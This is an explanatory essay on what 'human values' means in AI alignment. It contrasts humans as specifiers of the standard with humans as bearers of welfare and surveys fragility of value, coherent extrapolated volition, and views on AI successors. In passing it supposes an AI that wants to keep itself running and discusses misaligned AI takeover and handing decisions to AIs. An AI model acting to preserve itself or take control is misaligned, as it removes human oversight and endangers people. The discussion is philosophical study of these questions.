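# "Human values" in AI alignment: humans as specifiers and humans as bearers of value

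## Two things "human values" can mean

AI alignment is research that tries to make artificial intelligence systems pursue goals that people would endorse, including systems more capable than the people who build them. Researchers often say that AI should be aligned with human values. A version of this statement appears in the Asilomar AI Principles, guidelines from a conference of AI researchers in California. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) lists that version alongside others that refer to desires or intentions, and says that "value" in such statements is a placeholder for many things.

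The word "human" is also ambiguous. It can refer to the source of the standard, in which case an AI should act on the ideas in human minds about what makes a future good. It can also refer to who should benefit, in which case an AI should ensure that human beings live and fare well. The difference is usually hard to see because people's ideas of a good future include many thriving people. But suppose that an AI system manages a group of planets that no human will ever reach. It could apply a standard taken from humans by filling the planets with friendship, music and curiosity among whatever beings live there, but this would not make any human better off.

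### Specifiers and bearers

A *specifier* is someone whose mind determines the standard by which outcomes count as good or bad. A *bearer* is someone whose own life, welfare or survival counts. People also use "bearers of values" to mean those who hold certain opinions, but "bearer" never has that sense here. A man with firm views about opera is a bearer because it matters how his life goes, and he would be one even if he had no views at all.

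Most adults fill both roles, but it is possible to fill only one. For example, a woman might leave money in her will for the care of her cat. After she dies, her wishes still determine how the executor must spend the money, so she is the specifier. The cat benefits, though it has no idea what a will is. An infant is in much the same position as the cat. Its pain and survival count, but it has no views about how a civilization should treat minorities or forests.

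Some adults also seem better suited to being bearers of value than specifiers. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, doubt that human preferences are the right thing to align AI with, and note that some humans are sociopaths or sadists. One can want a sadist to have medical care and a decent life without wanting his tastes to shape the standard for AI. Artificial minds might also be bearers. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, consider both the danger of creating unaligned systems that threaten humanity and the danger of mistreating AI systems that merit moral consideration in their own right. If such an AI worked towards goals that its makers chose, it would be a bearer subject to a standard that others specified.

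The two roles can conflict within one person. Gabriel asks whether an agent should do what a person intends or what is good for that person, and gives several reasons why these differ. People choose things that harm them because they lack information, are addicted, or heavily discount the future. People who have lived with deprivation may also lower their hopes to match it and ask for less than they could reasonably claim. An AI that treats such a person only as a specifier will carry out the harmful or overly modest request, while an AI that treats her only as a bearer of value may overrule her.

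A being can also receive protection without being a bearer of value. Gabriel notes that an AI aligned with the preferences of people now alive would look after future people only if present people happen to care about them, and that this concern is likely to weaken for the distant future. He prefers to base the concern on the claim that future people themselves have value. Our great-great-grandchildren's welfare might get the same attention on either basis for a while, but on Gabriel's that attention would not lapse when present people lost interest.

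### Welfare and its sum

Saying that a bearer's welfare counts doesn't settle what welfare is. Philosophers usually sort the answers into three families. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and lacks pain. Desire theorists hold that it goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants, or what she would want if she were better informed. Objective-list theorists hold that several things are good for a person whether or not she enjoys or wants them. Gabriel reports that the most widespread accounts of well-being combine several goods of this sort, such as health, shelter, education, autonomy, social relationships and a sense of self-worth.

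The choice among these theories affects who can be a bearer of value. If only pleasure and pain matter, a machine that feels nothing has no welfare, however intelligent it is. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, an essay from the effective altruism community, notes that if satisfied preferences matter, an agent with preferences could count whether or not it is conscious. On a list theory, whether a machine can be a bearer largely depends on which goods are on the list.

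Desire theories also blur the line between the two roles. If welfare consists in getting what one wants, an AI that carries out a person's wishes benefits her by doing so, and it may seem pointless to ask whether she matters as specifier or as bearer. This thought has some appeal in a field that has relied heavily on preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) calls preference a central concept in both the theory and the practice of alignment, and argues that it should not be, because people construct their preferences out of values, norms and reasons, which makes preferences evidence of those deeper things and a poor final target. But even a committed desire theorist has trouble merging the roles completely. A woman may want a rainforest she will never visit to outlive her. If it does, her wish comes true, but many philosophers would deny that her life went any better. Those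 who accept that it did must say something similar about the owner of the cat, whom the executor would then benefit after her death.

Total utilitarianism is the view that the best outcome has the greatest sum of welfare, whoever has it. Ten beings with a welfare of 5 each make a total of 50; six beings with 9 each make 54, so the smaller population is the better outcome. In symbols, if *wᵢ(x)* is how well being *i* fares in outcome *x*, the value of the outcome is

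W(x) = w₁(x) + w₂(x) + … + wₙ(x).

The formula does not include the beings' names or species. Total utilitarianism is thus a view about bearers of value, and it gives humans no special place among them.

### What definitions of alignment leave open

The field's own definitions contain this ambiguity. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) asks whose "preferences, goals or well-being" AI systems should be aligned with. This list combines preferences and goals, which a specifier supplies, with well-being, which a bearer has. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) addresses what to take from specifiers. It asks what kind of information an alignment target should consist of, and weighs values against goals and preferences.

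Gabriel distinguishes six possible targets, which sort fairly well by the role they give humans. An AI might follow a person's instructions, her expressed intentions, the preferences her behaviour reveals, or the preferences she would have if she were rational and informed. In all four cases the person directs and the AI complies, more or less intelligently. It might instead do what is objectively in her interest, which makes her the beneficiary. People's beliefs still help specify this target, since Gabriel expects us to learn what well-being is partly from them. Or the AI might act on values, by which Gabriel means doing what it morally ought to do "as defined by the individual or society". Here humans specify the target again, but they can specify values that concern much more than themselves. Gabriel considers it an advantage that this target can include the welfare of animals, the intrinsic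 value of the natural world and the claims of people not yet born.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano defines alignment much more narrowly in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*. He calls an AI, A, aligned with its human operator, H, when A is trying to do what H wants it to do. He intends this *de dicto*, meaning that A must aim at "whatever H wants" under that description. In his example, an AI goes to buy apples because it believes H likes them, but H prefers oranges. The AI is mistaken but still aligned. On a *de re* reading, which concerns the thing H actually wants, the same AI would be misaligned. H is a specifier on both readings. If H wants to give all his money to a museum, an aligned A will try to help him do it, whether or not that leaves him better off.

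Other writers define alignment as sharing human preferences, but "share" is ambiguous. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* uses this definition and argues that, because humans strongly want to avoid death, AIs that share human preferences would probably try to preserve human beings. This inference holds if sharing the preference means wanting humans not to die. An AI might also share it the way two people share a fear of heights, each afraid for himself, and it would then try to keep itself running.

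Two commenters on LessWrong, a forum where much writing on alignment appears, disagree on this point. They are responding to *sympathy for the model or welfare concerns as takeover risk*, a post about whether concern for the welfare of AI systems could help them take power. One commenter defines an aligned AI as one that wants everything that humans collectively want "and nothing else". Such an AI would care only about us and would politely decline any moral standing of its own. The other takes alignment to mean a shared set of values. On this view, someone who extends empathy to every sentient being would want an aligned AI to do the same, and so to value its own life, since it may be sentient. The first commenter replies that an AI aligned with human values need not want a beach in Hawai'i and a piña colada for itself: "It specifically means that it wants those things for us."

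The reply rules out a confusion between wanting good things for people and merely wanting the kinds of things that people want. It does not settle which role humans have, and the commenter in fact gives two different accounts. One is formal, and the commenter credits it to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early alignment research group: the AI ranks outcomes exactly as humanity does, with individual rankings combined in some suitable way, for instance by putting each person's utility function on a common scale and adding them up. If *uᵢ(x)* is how strongly person *i* favours outcome *x*, that gives

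U(x) = u₁(x) + u₂(x) + … + uₙ(x).

*U* resembles the total utilitarian's sum, *W*, but *U* adds up what people want for the world, while *W* adds up how well lives go. A woman alive today can rank futures in which she is dead, so her preferences about those futures count toward *U* even though she contributes nothing to *W* in them. An infant's life counts toward *W*, but the infant has few if any preferences about the world to add to *U*.

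In the commenter's other account, the only safe final goal for an AI is the collective well-being of all humans. This is *W* with every non-human left out, and it can rank futures differently from *U*. For example, suppose there are no people in either of two futures, one with living forests and one with bare rock. If people care about forests for their own sake, *U* ranks the future with forests higher. The sum of human well-being is zero in both, so an AI that pursued only that sum would have no reason to prefer either.

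Someone in the thread raises a related objection that if humanity on reflection came to value an AI as a being that matters morally, an aligned AI should value itself too. The commenter answers that it would, but only because humans value it. Similarly, the law protects the flowers in my garden from my neighbour because I care about them, and it lets him dig up his own. On this view, humans are the only bearers of value, and everything else has whatever protection they choose to give it. The objector could reply that if human values hold that such a being matters in itself, an AI that values itself only because humans do has misread those values.

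### Four futures

The two readings would hardly need separating if humans and their values could only survive or perish together. For most disasters, this is close to true. An asteroid that killed every human would also destroy the only minds known to hold human values. Advanced AI is different because, as *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* points out, the alternative to a human civilization might be an AI civilization rather than an empty universe.

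The *pattern* is the whole content of what humans value, considered apart from who holds it. It includes things like love, fairness, play and the wish to understand, together with the weights people give them. The fragility thesis is the claim that goals missing even one important part of the pattern could lose nearly all of a future's worth. A *successor* is a non-human being or civilization that takes humanity's place in shaping the future. Humans could live on under a successor. For example, *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues for giving AIs most high-stakes decisions and suggests a compromise in which humans keep the resources nearest to them.

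Crossing the survival of humans with the survival of the pattern gives four futures:

| | Humanlike values shape the future | Other values, or none, shape the future |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans survive** | *Both kept.* People live on, and they or their machines build a future by human standards. | *Humans kept, values lost.* People live on in some corner, perhaps in comfort, while systems with unrelated goals decide everything else. |
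| **Humans die out** | *Values kept, humans lost.* A successor civilization loves, argues, makes art and treats its members fairly, and no human is there. | *Both lost.* Nothing remains, or a successor fills the universe with something that no human would care about. |

The table simplifies in several ways. Humans may survive and still live badly. "Humans" may also mean either the people alive at the time of the choice or the species as a whole, and everyone now living might die while the species continues through a new generation grown from frozen embryos. The line between the columns is not sharp either. Bentham's Bulldog distinguishes AIs that roughly mirror human values from AIs that reflect on what is best and follow the answer even where it departs from current practice. A successor of the second kind could start with human values and reason its way far from them. Some human values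 also refer to the person who holds them, such as caring about "my children", and it is unclear what it would mean to preserve these values once the original holders are gone.

The choice of reading matters in the two cells of this rough table where either values or humans are kept, but not both. When both are kept, the standard drawn from human minds governs and there are humans to benefit, and when both are lost, neither is true. If values are kept and humans are lost, people have done all they could for the future as specifiers, but every human bearer of value is dead. If humans are kept and values are lost, there are still people whose lives can go well or badly, but their ideas of a good future no longer decide what happens outside their own small part of the world.

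## Humans as the source of the standard

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warn that advanced AI would kill everyone. They also argue that human minds contain the only standard we know of for telling a good future from a worthless one, and that a good future will not come about unless something powerful acts on that standard. The future doesn't have to look human to meet it. On this view, humans matter as specifiers. Yudkowsky gave the best-known case for this view in *Value is Fragile* (2009).

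### The fragility argument

Yudkowsky claims that a future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it have a "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals". Metamorals are the standards people use to criticise and revise their morals, such as the idea that a rule is unfair if its makers would not accept it themselves. He admits that the post does not prove this claim, and estimates that the full defence draws on three quarters of what he had written for the blog Overcoming Bias.

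The argument starts with the origin of human values. Natural selection favoured genes that led to more copies of themselves. It produced animals that feel hunger, lust, curiosity and affection, which tended to result in surviving offspring, but not animals that try to copy their genes. People now act on these feelings whether or not offspring result. Couples who use contraception still enjoy sex, and parents love adopted children. In AI research terms, things that were once only instrumentally useful for reproduction have become terminal values, which people pursue for their own sake. There is no particular reason to expect a mind with a different origin to share these values.

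These values are also numerous. The complexity thesis is the claim that one cannot reduce what humans value to one or a few simple goals. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, illustrates it by supposing, for the sake of argument, that human psychology amounts to a function with hundreds of parts:

H(x) = h₁(x) + h₂(x) + … + h₂₄₅(x).

If human values had 245 parts, a designer who gave an AI ten moral principles would transfer, at best, rough copies of ten of them. The AI will go wrong wherever a copy is inaccurate, and it will ignore the other 235 parts. For instance, it might keep everyone safe from harm by taking away their liberty.

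Yudkowsky argues that even a very intelligent AI would not fill this gap on its own, because it would judge any change to its goals by the goals it already has. His standard example is a paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that chooses whichever action leads to the most paperclips. If it started to care about music, it would make fewer paperclips, so it has a reason not to start. It may know that humans find paperclips pointless, but that does not affect the number of paperclips. Good things come about because something that values them acts to create them, and this AI does not value them.

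None of this yet explains why a future with one part of value missing would be worth almost nothing rather than somewhat less. If value is a sum like *H*, losing one term leaves 244. But an AI with limited matter and energy will spend them on what its goals include, and it may strip resources from everything else. Some parts of value may also combine more like factors in a product than terms in a sum, a possibility that the philosopher William MacAskill discusses in *Better Futures* (2025). Suppose a future scores 1, 1 and 0 on three features, each rated from 0 to 1. The sum is 2 out of a possible 3, but the product is 0. Yudkowsky needs at least a few parts of human value to behave like this, though he doesn't claim that all of them do.

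Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, looks for a more formal argument in *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024). The closest he has seen is known as "extremal Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. Exam marks are a decent guide to what ordinary students have learned. But a student who wants the highest possible mark can steal the answer key, and that mark is then no evidence of learning. Similarly, slightly wrong goals may track true value across familiar situations, but a powerful AI searches a far larger range of possibilities for whatever scores highest, and there the correlation may break down. If it breaks down completely, the outcome the AI picks will be about as valuable, on average, as a random arrangement of matter, which has no value. Carlsmith doesn't think this argument is airtight, because someone still has to explain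 when and why the correlation breaks down.

### Three missing parts

Yudkowsky's own evidence for fragility consists of imagined minds that each have nearly all of human value but lack one thing. Carlsmith credits the researcher Katja Grace with observing that these are rather specific ways of being slightly different from us, so much of the case for fragility depends on how convincing the examples are.

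The first mind lacks boredom. It finds a single, highly optimized experience and replays it until the end of time, throughout the region of space it can reach. It may seem that any intelligent mind would need boredom, since an agent that never tries anything new will miss better options. AI researchers study this as the tradeoff between exploration and exploitation. Imagine an agent with ten slot machines and a million plays. It should use some early plays to learn which machine pays best. But once the likely gain from further checking is smaller than the cost, it should play the best machine it has found every time. If *r(xₜ)* is the payoff from the machine it picks on play *t*, the agent is maximizing

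r(x₁) + r(x₂) + … + r(xₙ),

and nothing in this sum penalises repetition. To get something like human boredom, one would have to add a bonus to each term that shrinks the more often the agent has made the same choice. Humans seem to have such a bonus. Yudkowsky thinks that most possible maximizers would not.

Another mind Yudkowsky imagines wants the feelings that humans most enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real. It feels as though it has made a great discovery, met the perfect lover or helped a friend, but none of this has happened. Yudkowsky says the mind would build a good future if it wanted both the feelings and the real things behind them.

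In the last case, which is the reverse, an AI cares about real discoveries but gives no weight to subjective experience, so it fills the universe with machinery that makes discoveries and feels nothing. Yudkowsky isn't sure this is possible, since he is still partly confused about consciousness. If it is, he thinks a universe that nobody experiences might as well not exist. On this point, the standard in human minds requires bearers of value, but they don't have to be human.

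These futures may be worth something. A total utilitarian who thinks welfare is pleasure could rank endless repetition of the best experience above every other future. Carlsmith reports that some of his friends accept repeated bliss, or a life of ideal experiences without contact with reality. By their standards, Yudkowsky has described something good. In *Losing the Future*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares consider galaxies full of the smallest brains that can feel maximum pleasure. They call this dystopian and probably a tragedy compared with the richer future that could have existed. Someone could agree that it would be a tragic waste of an opportunity and still think the pleasure is worth a great deal.

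Soares also seems less sure than Yudkowsky was about the unconscious universe. In 2022 he wrote that humanity, on reflection, might strongly prefer a universe of evolved creatures going about their business to an empty one, even if none of the creatures were conscious. The cases therefore make a good argument that small omissions can lose a great deal of value, but they are weaker evidence that any one omission leaves nothing of value.

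### How humans can fix a standard that isn't about them

Yudkowsky expects some readers to find his thesis provincial, because they can imagine a galaxy of beings quite unlike us who find their own lives fascinating, and they see no reason to impose human tastes on it. He replies that he would welcome such a galaxy, and that it is what the future looks like if things go right. This reply makes sense only if human minds can determine the standard without the standard being about humans.

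*The Meaning of Right* (2008) sets out Yudkowsky's theory of what moral words mean. He treats "right" as a function with one input, the action being judged, rather than one that also takes in a person and checks the action against what she approves of. When he calls an action right, he is applying a particular and very long list of considerations, including whether everyone survived, whether people are happy, whether they control their own lives and whether there has been justice. The list also includes the arguments that would change his mind if he heard them. Nobody can write it all down, and people use it every day without knowing most of what is on it.

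He tests this by imagining a pill that would make him want to kill people. On his account, murder would still be wrong after he took it, because "right" refers to the original considerations, and those still count against killing. He would kill people, but something other than morality would be motivating him. If "right" meant whatever he happens to want, the pill would make murder right.

The metre was once defined in a similar way. From 1889 to 1960 it was the distance between two marks on a metal bar near Paris. The bar determined what "metre" meant, but measurements in metres described the objects measured, not the bar. If someone had melted the bar down, a ten-metre tree would have stayed ten metres tall, and trees had heights in metres long before the bar was cast. Likewise, if humans determine what "good" refers to and then die out, cruelty to the surviving animals will still be bad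 in our current sense of the word.

In 1960 scientists redefined the metre using a wavelength of light instead of a metal bar, and the heights of objects did not change. A standard can move to a new carrier if someone copies it accurately, so in principle a successor could carry the human standard after all humans had died. But measuring a bar is easy, and nobody has yet measured the considerations in human minds, which people can't list themselves. If those minds vanished before anything had inherited the standard, it would still apply to the universe, but nothing would act on it. Yudkowsky thinks it would not come back, because nothing left would want to bring it back.

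A moral realist may object that goodness doesn't depend on human minds even for its definition. If there are moral truths that any sufficiently good reasoner would discover and obey, an AI could find them without inheriting our values in detail. Bentham's Bulldog hopes for something close to this from morally reflective AIs. Yudkowsky says he spent part of his youth looking for such an external morality and found no evidence of one. He also thinks that possible minds vary too widely for any argument to persuade them all, and that a paperclip maximizer would understand a moral argument without being moved by it. He adds that if a great light in the sky announced that pain is better than happiness, it would still be up to us whether to obey. This last point shows that people would not accept just any command from outside, but it doesn't show that there are no moral truths. A realist can say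 that we would reject the light's command because we already have some grasp of them.

Another worry is that each person's "right" might refer to a different list. Yudkowsky imagines three people who find a pie, and says the fair division is a third each even if one of them is a psychopath who insists on having all of it. For other people, he relies on what humans have in common. He sees much reason to hope that "neurologically intact" humans would agree, especially if they knew all the facts and had a million years to think, but he adds that their views might not end up closer.

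### Coherent extrapolated volition

If nobody can write the standard down, an AI will have to work it out from human minds. In 2004, several years before the posts on fragility and metaethics, Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the idea that an AI should do what humans would want if they knew more and had thought longer.

The procedure starts with everyone alive when it runs, about six billion people when Yudkowsky was writing. The programmers get no extra say. The AI models each person's mind in as much detail as necessary and predicts how that person's wishes would change under certain improvements. Yudkowsky explains these with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, when it is actually in box B. A Fred who *knew more* would ask for box B, so box B is what he wants in the relevant sense. *Thinking faster* means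 working through problems he would solve if he had more time. Fred may also want to kill a man he hates while wishing he were free of hatred. If he would be horrified by the killing once the hatred had faded, the AI should work from the wishes of the person he *wishes he were*. The AI also predicts how people would develop if they had *grown up farther together*, arguing with and influencing one another, since nobody forms their values in isolation.

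Yudkowsky wants the AI to keep track of several ways its predictions can go wrong. He uses "spread" for cases where it can't predict what a person would come to want, and "muddle" for cases where the wishes contradict each other. "Distance" measures how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as he is now. Fred would accept the point about box B at once, but he might need years of education to understand some of his other extrapolated wishes.

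The AI then looks for wishes that cohere across humanity. It considers how strong and clear a wish is as well as how many people share it, so a strong and clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak and muddled one held by 60%. Yudkowsky initially thought the AI should also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, if our distant future selves would probably place enormous value on cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, that might justify protecting the cheesecakes we have, but not making everyone fill their lives with cheesecake. In the same paper, he reconsiders building these rules in from the start, because they might prevent people from replacing a bad first version with a much better one.

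CEV's output is the code humanity would want the AI to run. That might be another method of extrapolation, a different kind of AI, a constitution, or an orderly shutdown. Yudkowsky describes CEV as a way to ask what solution we want, and he doesn't assume that people would choose to live under it forever. CEV takes human wishes as its input, including the wish to stay alive, so it protects living humans through what they want.

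The case of infants shows how much the procedure relies on specifiers to protect everyone else. Nothing in a six-month-old's mind aims at becoming an adult, so Yudkowsky fears that an AI that extrapolated and granted each infant's wishes separately might produce superintelligent infants who never grow up in any human sense. He relies instead on other people's wishes about what should happen to infants. The AI does not at first consult chimpanzees, which some critics consider unjust, but humanity's extrapolated wishes could add them in a later round.

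Humanity's extrapolated wishes could be bad. Yudkowsky imagines a case in which only 20% of people turn out to care about kindness. The other 80% might let anyone with a computer create innocent minds and torture them, since the rule would not harm the majority. He accepts that this could happen, but he refuses to prevent it by writing in a list of rights, because the programmers would then be imposing their own morality on everyone. He expects that if he wrote ten rights himself, at least three would be wrong. He would consider letting a "Last Judge" look at the predicted result and stop the AI, but not steer it.

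On Yudkowsky's later account of "right", the torture in this example would be wrong whatever the 80% wanted. CEV is therefore a fallible method for finding the standard. Yudkowsky says that it would have no moral authority over him and that he might disagree with it.

### Cosmopolitan value

Cosmopolitan value is a standard by which strange and non-human lives are good to the extent that we would consider them good if we fully understood them. Yudkowsky's article *Cosmopolitan value* (2017) connects it with a pattern in history. People have often found foreigners' customs repugnant or baffling and learned only later that these were good lives too. A cosmopolitan applies this lesson in advance and assumes that aliens or machines may have valuable lives that we would not appreciate at first sight.

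Yudkowsky considers himself a cosmopolitan. He thinks his disagreement with people who would let AIs go their own way is about what the AIs would do. If those people could see and fully understand a universe that a paperclip maximizer had built, he predicts they would be as horrified as he is. His prediction is probably right about paperclips, but it is less convincing for repeated bliss. Carlsmith's friends know exactly what that future contains and approve of it anyway, so the disagreement there does seem to be about values.

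Soares rejects the objection that a cosmopolitan shouldn't favour human values over alien ones. He argues that cosmopolitanism is itself a human value with definite content, and that it doesn't tell us to average our preferences with those of every other species. If aliens were about to wipe out a weaker species and felt no sympathy for it, a cosmopolitan would care about both species and protect the victims. She would not care less about the victims as a compromise with the attackers.

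In 2022 Soares used this standard to rank who, or what, might control the part of the universe that we could reach. From best to worst, his order was:

1. humans with the help of a friendly superintelligence, meaning a vastly more capable AI that aims at what we would ideally want;
2. humans who somehow never build superintelligence;
3. a randomly chosen alien species that acts on its own extrapolated wishes;
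4. a superintelligence that humans built without successfully aligning it.

He guessed the value falls by a large factor at each step. He was fairly optimistic about unaided humans, provided they stayed free to spread out and try new ways of living and no aliens overpowered them. In that case, he put the chance of some kind of utopia at roughly 80%. He still thought giving up superintelligence for good would be a catastrophic mistake, because human brains are poorly suited to working out how to use a universe.

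Soares ranks aliens third because he expects them to share some of our values, having evolved under similar pressures, but not the particular mix that makes up cosmopolitan value. He is very unsure how many would be conscious. He puts AI last because nobody would have bred it to live among others and raise young, and he thinks training for capability alone is less likely to produce anything we would recognise as kindness. He gives a 90% chance that fewer than 1 in 100 randomly produced superintelligences would be conscious. He describes all these figures as off-the-cuff, and the order of aliens and AI depends on untested guesses about where consciousness and kindness come from. Still, the ranking shows that he hopes humans will eventually change into, or make way for, very different kinds of minds, and that he objects to misaligned AI because it would build something dull.

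Yudkowsky and Soares take the same view in *Losing the Future*. They say they don't much care whether our descendants or creations have two eyes or five in a billion years. They would like the galaxies to be "full of entities who care about one another, having fun". They doubt that AI will bring this about by itself. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, played well without pleasure or pain, and they suspect that a superintelligence could run a universe efficiently without either. In that case, happiness will exist in the far future only if something wants it to. They put the chance that a superintelligence would care about consciousness at significantly less than 50%, and the chance that it would care about happy experiences lower still, though they say they would not be shocked to be wrong.

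### Whether other humans are fit to specify

If slightly wrong goals ruin the future, it matters how much people's values differ. Carlsmith argues that the case against AI may also apply to many people. The extremal Goodhart argument sets no minimum size for a harmful difference in values. Classical utilitarians want to create as much happiness as possible, while negative utilitarians want only to prevent suffering. In ordinary life they give to the same charities, but with unlimited power the classical utilitarian would fill the universe with bliss and the negative utilitarian might prefer to leave it empty. Two classical utilitarians could also conflict if each had a slightly different idea of perfect pleasure and considered the other's version worthless.

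Carlsmith also applies an explanation of AI misalignment to humans. Soares expects the first powerful AIs to have a tangle of conflicting drives, and to resolve the conflicts in ways that depend on accidents. Yudkowsky adds that reality corrects false beliefs but not bad goals, so reflection can lead such a mind almost anywhere. Humans also have conflicting drives, and it isn't obvious what would stop their reflection from doing the same. Selfishness makes the problem worse, because if Bob wants the best for Bob and Sally wants the best for Sally, they disagree about the future even though their psychology is identical.

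Taken to its extreme, this reasoning would lead each person to trust nobody else with the future. It would even give people reason to distrust themselves a year from now, if a book or a love affair had changed them a little. Other people would still matter as bearers of value, but as specifiers they would be no more use than a paperclip maximizer. Carlsmith presents this as the conclusion the premises lead to unless someone adds something to block it. He doesn't hold the view himself or attribute it to Yudkowsky.

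The obvious assumption to add is convergence, meaning that nearly everyone would reach similar values after enough thought. Today's differences would then be like those between people halfway through the same calculation. Yudkowsky hopes for this because humans share a brain design and, to a large extent, a sense of what counts as a good argument. Carlsmith agrees that these similarities are real and that an AI may lack them, but he calls robust convergence a strong and convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. More knowledge might well settle the dispute over the diamond, but it is harder to see which fact would settle the one between Yudkowsky and a friend of Carlsmith's who is content with repeated bliss.

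CEV reduces the danger somewhat, because it doesn't put any one person in charge. Where people's extrapolated wishes conflict, the AI is supposed to hold back or leave options open, and if the conflict is too great it should shut down safely. This would make it harder for a small group to ruin the future for everyone else, though it might not stop a large majority like Yudkowsky's unkind 80%. An AI that shuts down doesn't build a good future, so CEV still needs a fair amount of convergence to work.

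People who never agree could still compromise. Forethought, the research group that published MacAskill's series, describes two ways for a society to hit a narrow target. The society might converge on the right moral view and act on it, or the people who hold that view might get most of what they want by bargaining with the rest. Suppose that two groups each think the other's ideal is worthless, and that there are a hundred galaxies. If one group takes them all, the other gets nothing it values, but if they split the galaxies equally, each gets half of what it could have had. That is a serious loss, but much smaller than the collapse the fragility thesis predicts. If there are billions of groups, each with a tiny share and no interest in anyone else's, each loses almost everything it could have had. Sharing also fails when groups care about what happens in each other's galaxies, as they would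 if one group were torturing someone. So compromise works best where values already overlap a good deal.

Another reply is that selfish wishes take few resources to satisfy. A person can use only so many houses, so even a mostly selfish person who had whole galaxies might devote nearly all of them to his more generous values. Carlsmith's reservation about this reply, as about convergence, is that it is convenient and unproven. He also asks why, if human wishes can be fully satisfied with limited resources, one couldn't build an AI whose wishes can be too.

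One can also deny that value is so fragile among humans. Carlsmith himself expects that a great many people would do far better than paperclips if they had control. This is a sensible position, but it means the original argument needs more support. If value can survive the differences between a Buddhist monk and a hedge fund manager, then not every small difference destroys it, and defenders of the fragility thesis have to explain why the differences between humans and AIs would. They can point to humans' shared evolutionary history and to the missing-part cases, but they can't rely only on the general claim that nearly right goals lead to worthless futures.

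Carlsmith suggests that much of the trouble comes from imagining a single agent with total control. People have always had different values, and they live together partly because laws, rivals and mutual dependence keep any one of them from taking over. That makes alignment look more like a balance-of-power problem. Values still matter, in his view, because a balanced world of staple maximizers and thumbtack maximizers would be little better than a single paperclip maximizer. Good values need enough power behind them to survive, but may not need total control.

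A commenter on the essay goes further, arguing that if adding powerful beings with different values always made things worse for us, ordinary population growth would be bad for us too, because every new person has slightly different values and reduces our share of power. Yet hardly anyone thinks they would be better off on an Earth with 800 million people than on one with 8 billion. The commenter concludes that an argument that condemns population growth must be flawed. The comparison is fair for AIs that are roughly as capable as people and live under the same laws and customs, and the commenter allows that it could fail if AIs were warlike or banded together against humans. But it doesn't cover the AIs that worry Yudkowsky and Soares, which would be so much more powerful than humans that they would gain nothing from trading with us.

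## Humans as those whose lives count

Under coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), infants are safe because adults want them to be. In *The Case for Animal Rights*, Tom Regan (1985) criticises a theory with a similar structure, crude contractarianism, which holds that morality consists of rules that people agree to follow. Young children and animals can't join the agreement, so the rules protect them only if enough of its members are fond of them. Regan objects that someone who tortured a child would wrong the child, even if nobody else were upset. The parallel with CEV isn't exact, since adults may want infants to be safe for the infants' own sake, but the protection is still indirect.

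People who see humans as bearers of value hold that a child's life counts directly, no matter whose values shape the rest of the universe. A civilization with admirable values would still have done something terrible if it had killed her to make room for itself. They disagree about what has to survive, which might be the people alive now, the human species, or whoever belongs to one's own kind.

### Existing people and the species

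Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes about the economics of AI, compares three moral views in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*. The first is total utilitarianism applied to the very long run, under which he thinks alignment may be roughly neutral. The second is species preservationism, the view that humanity's continuation matters in itself, beyond the welfare of its members. The third cares mainly about people who exist now or will exist soon. The second and third treat humans as bearers of value, and both favour alignment if, as Barnett expects, aligned AIs would keep people alive.

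The two views lead to different conclusions when the species and its present members have different interests. Barnett supposes that delaying a cure for ageing by a hundred years would reduce the chance of human extinction by one percentage point. A species preservationist would accept the delay, although billions of people would die sooner than they had to. Those people would have good reason to refuse, since they would be exchanging a small risk of death for near-certain death.

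Barnett thinks extinction caused by AI would be bad mainly because everyone alive at the time would die. He doesn't consider this far worse than billions of people dying from ageing over several decades, which they already face. He suspects that those who do consider it far worse care about the species over and above anyone in it, and he compares them to nationalists who put the survival of the nation above the welfare of its people.

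He has also coined the word "shumanity" for the set of all humans now alive, in contrast to humanity, which includes everyone who will ever live. Without a cure for ageing, shumanity and its mixture of values will be gone in little more than a century, while humanity will carry on. Barnett argues that replacement by AIs might not be much worse than this ordinary turnover, because in both cases everyone now alive dies and something new continues in their place. He calls both a great loss and says he doesn't mean it would be fine if everyone died.

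The comparison between grandchildren and AIs holds only for what people leave behind when they die. Our grandchildren usually succeed us without killing us, but a woman killed at 30 in an AI takeover loses fifty years she would otherwise have lived. Barnett can count those lost years against the takeover. He claims that once we count them, it isn't clear why human heirs should be much better than artificial ones.

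One reply is that children, through shared genes and culture, have on average many of the same values as their parents, while we have no similar assurance about AIs. Present people also inherited their institutions from earlier generations and have obligations to later ones, so they may have no right to hand over their descendants' influence to machines. In the appeal to genes and culture, the next generation matters because it reliably carries on our standard. That makes humans specifiers, and the same reasoning would apply equally to an AI that inherited the standard just as reliably. Only the appeal to obligations concerns our descendants as people to whom we owe something, though it is hard to say who would be wronged if they never came to exist.

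Barnett answers the first point by saying that the AIs people build won't be arbitrary minds, because human data and human training methods will shape them. Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023) goes further and counts as "genes" whatever parts of us code for our behaviour and that of our descendants. In this sense, it says, most human genes have been in culture for at least ten thousand years, and people are now passing them on to AIs. The AIs would then be our descendants, and an instinct to fight them because they are strange would be an evolutionary mistake.

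This is a useful reminder that DNA is only part of what parents pass on. But what natural selection favors doesn't determine what we should do. It favors reproduction, and people can still reasonably use contraception. Calling AIs our descendants also doesn't settle how they may treat us, since a son who inherits his mother's manners, politics and taste in music still may not kill her to get her house.

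### Containers and their contents

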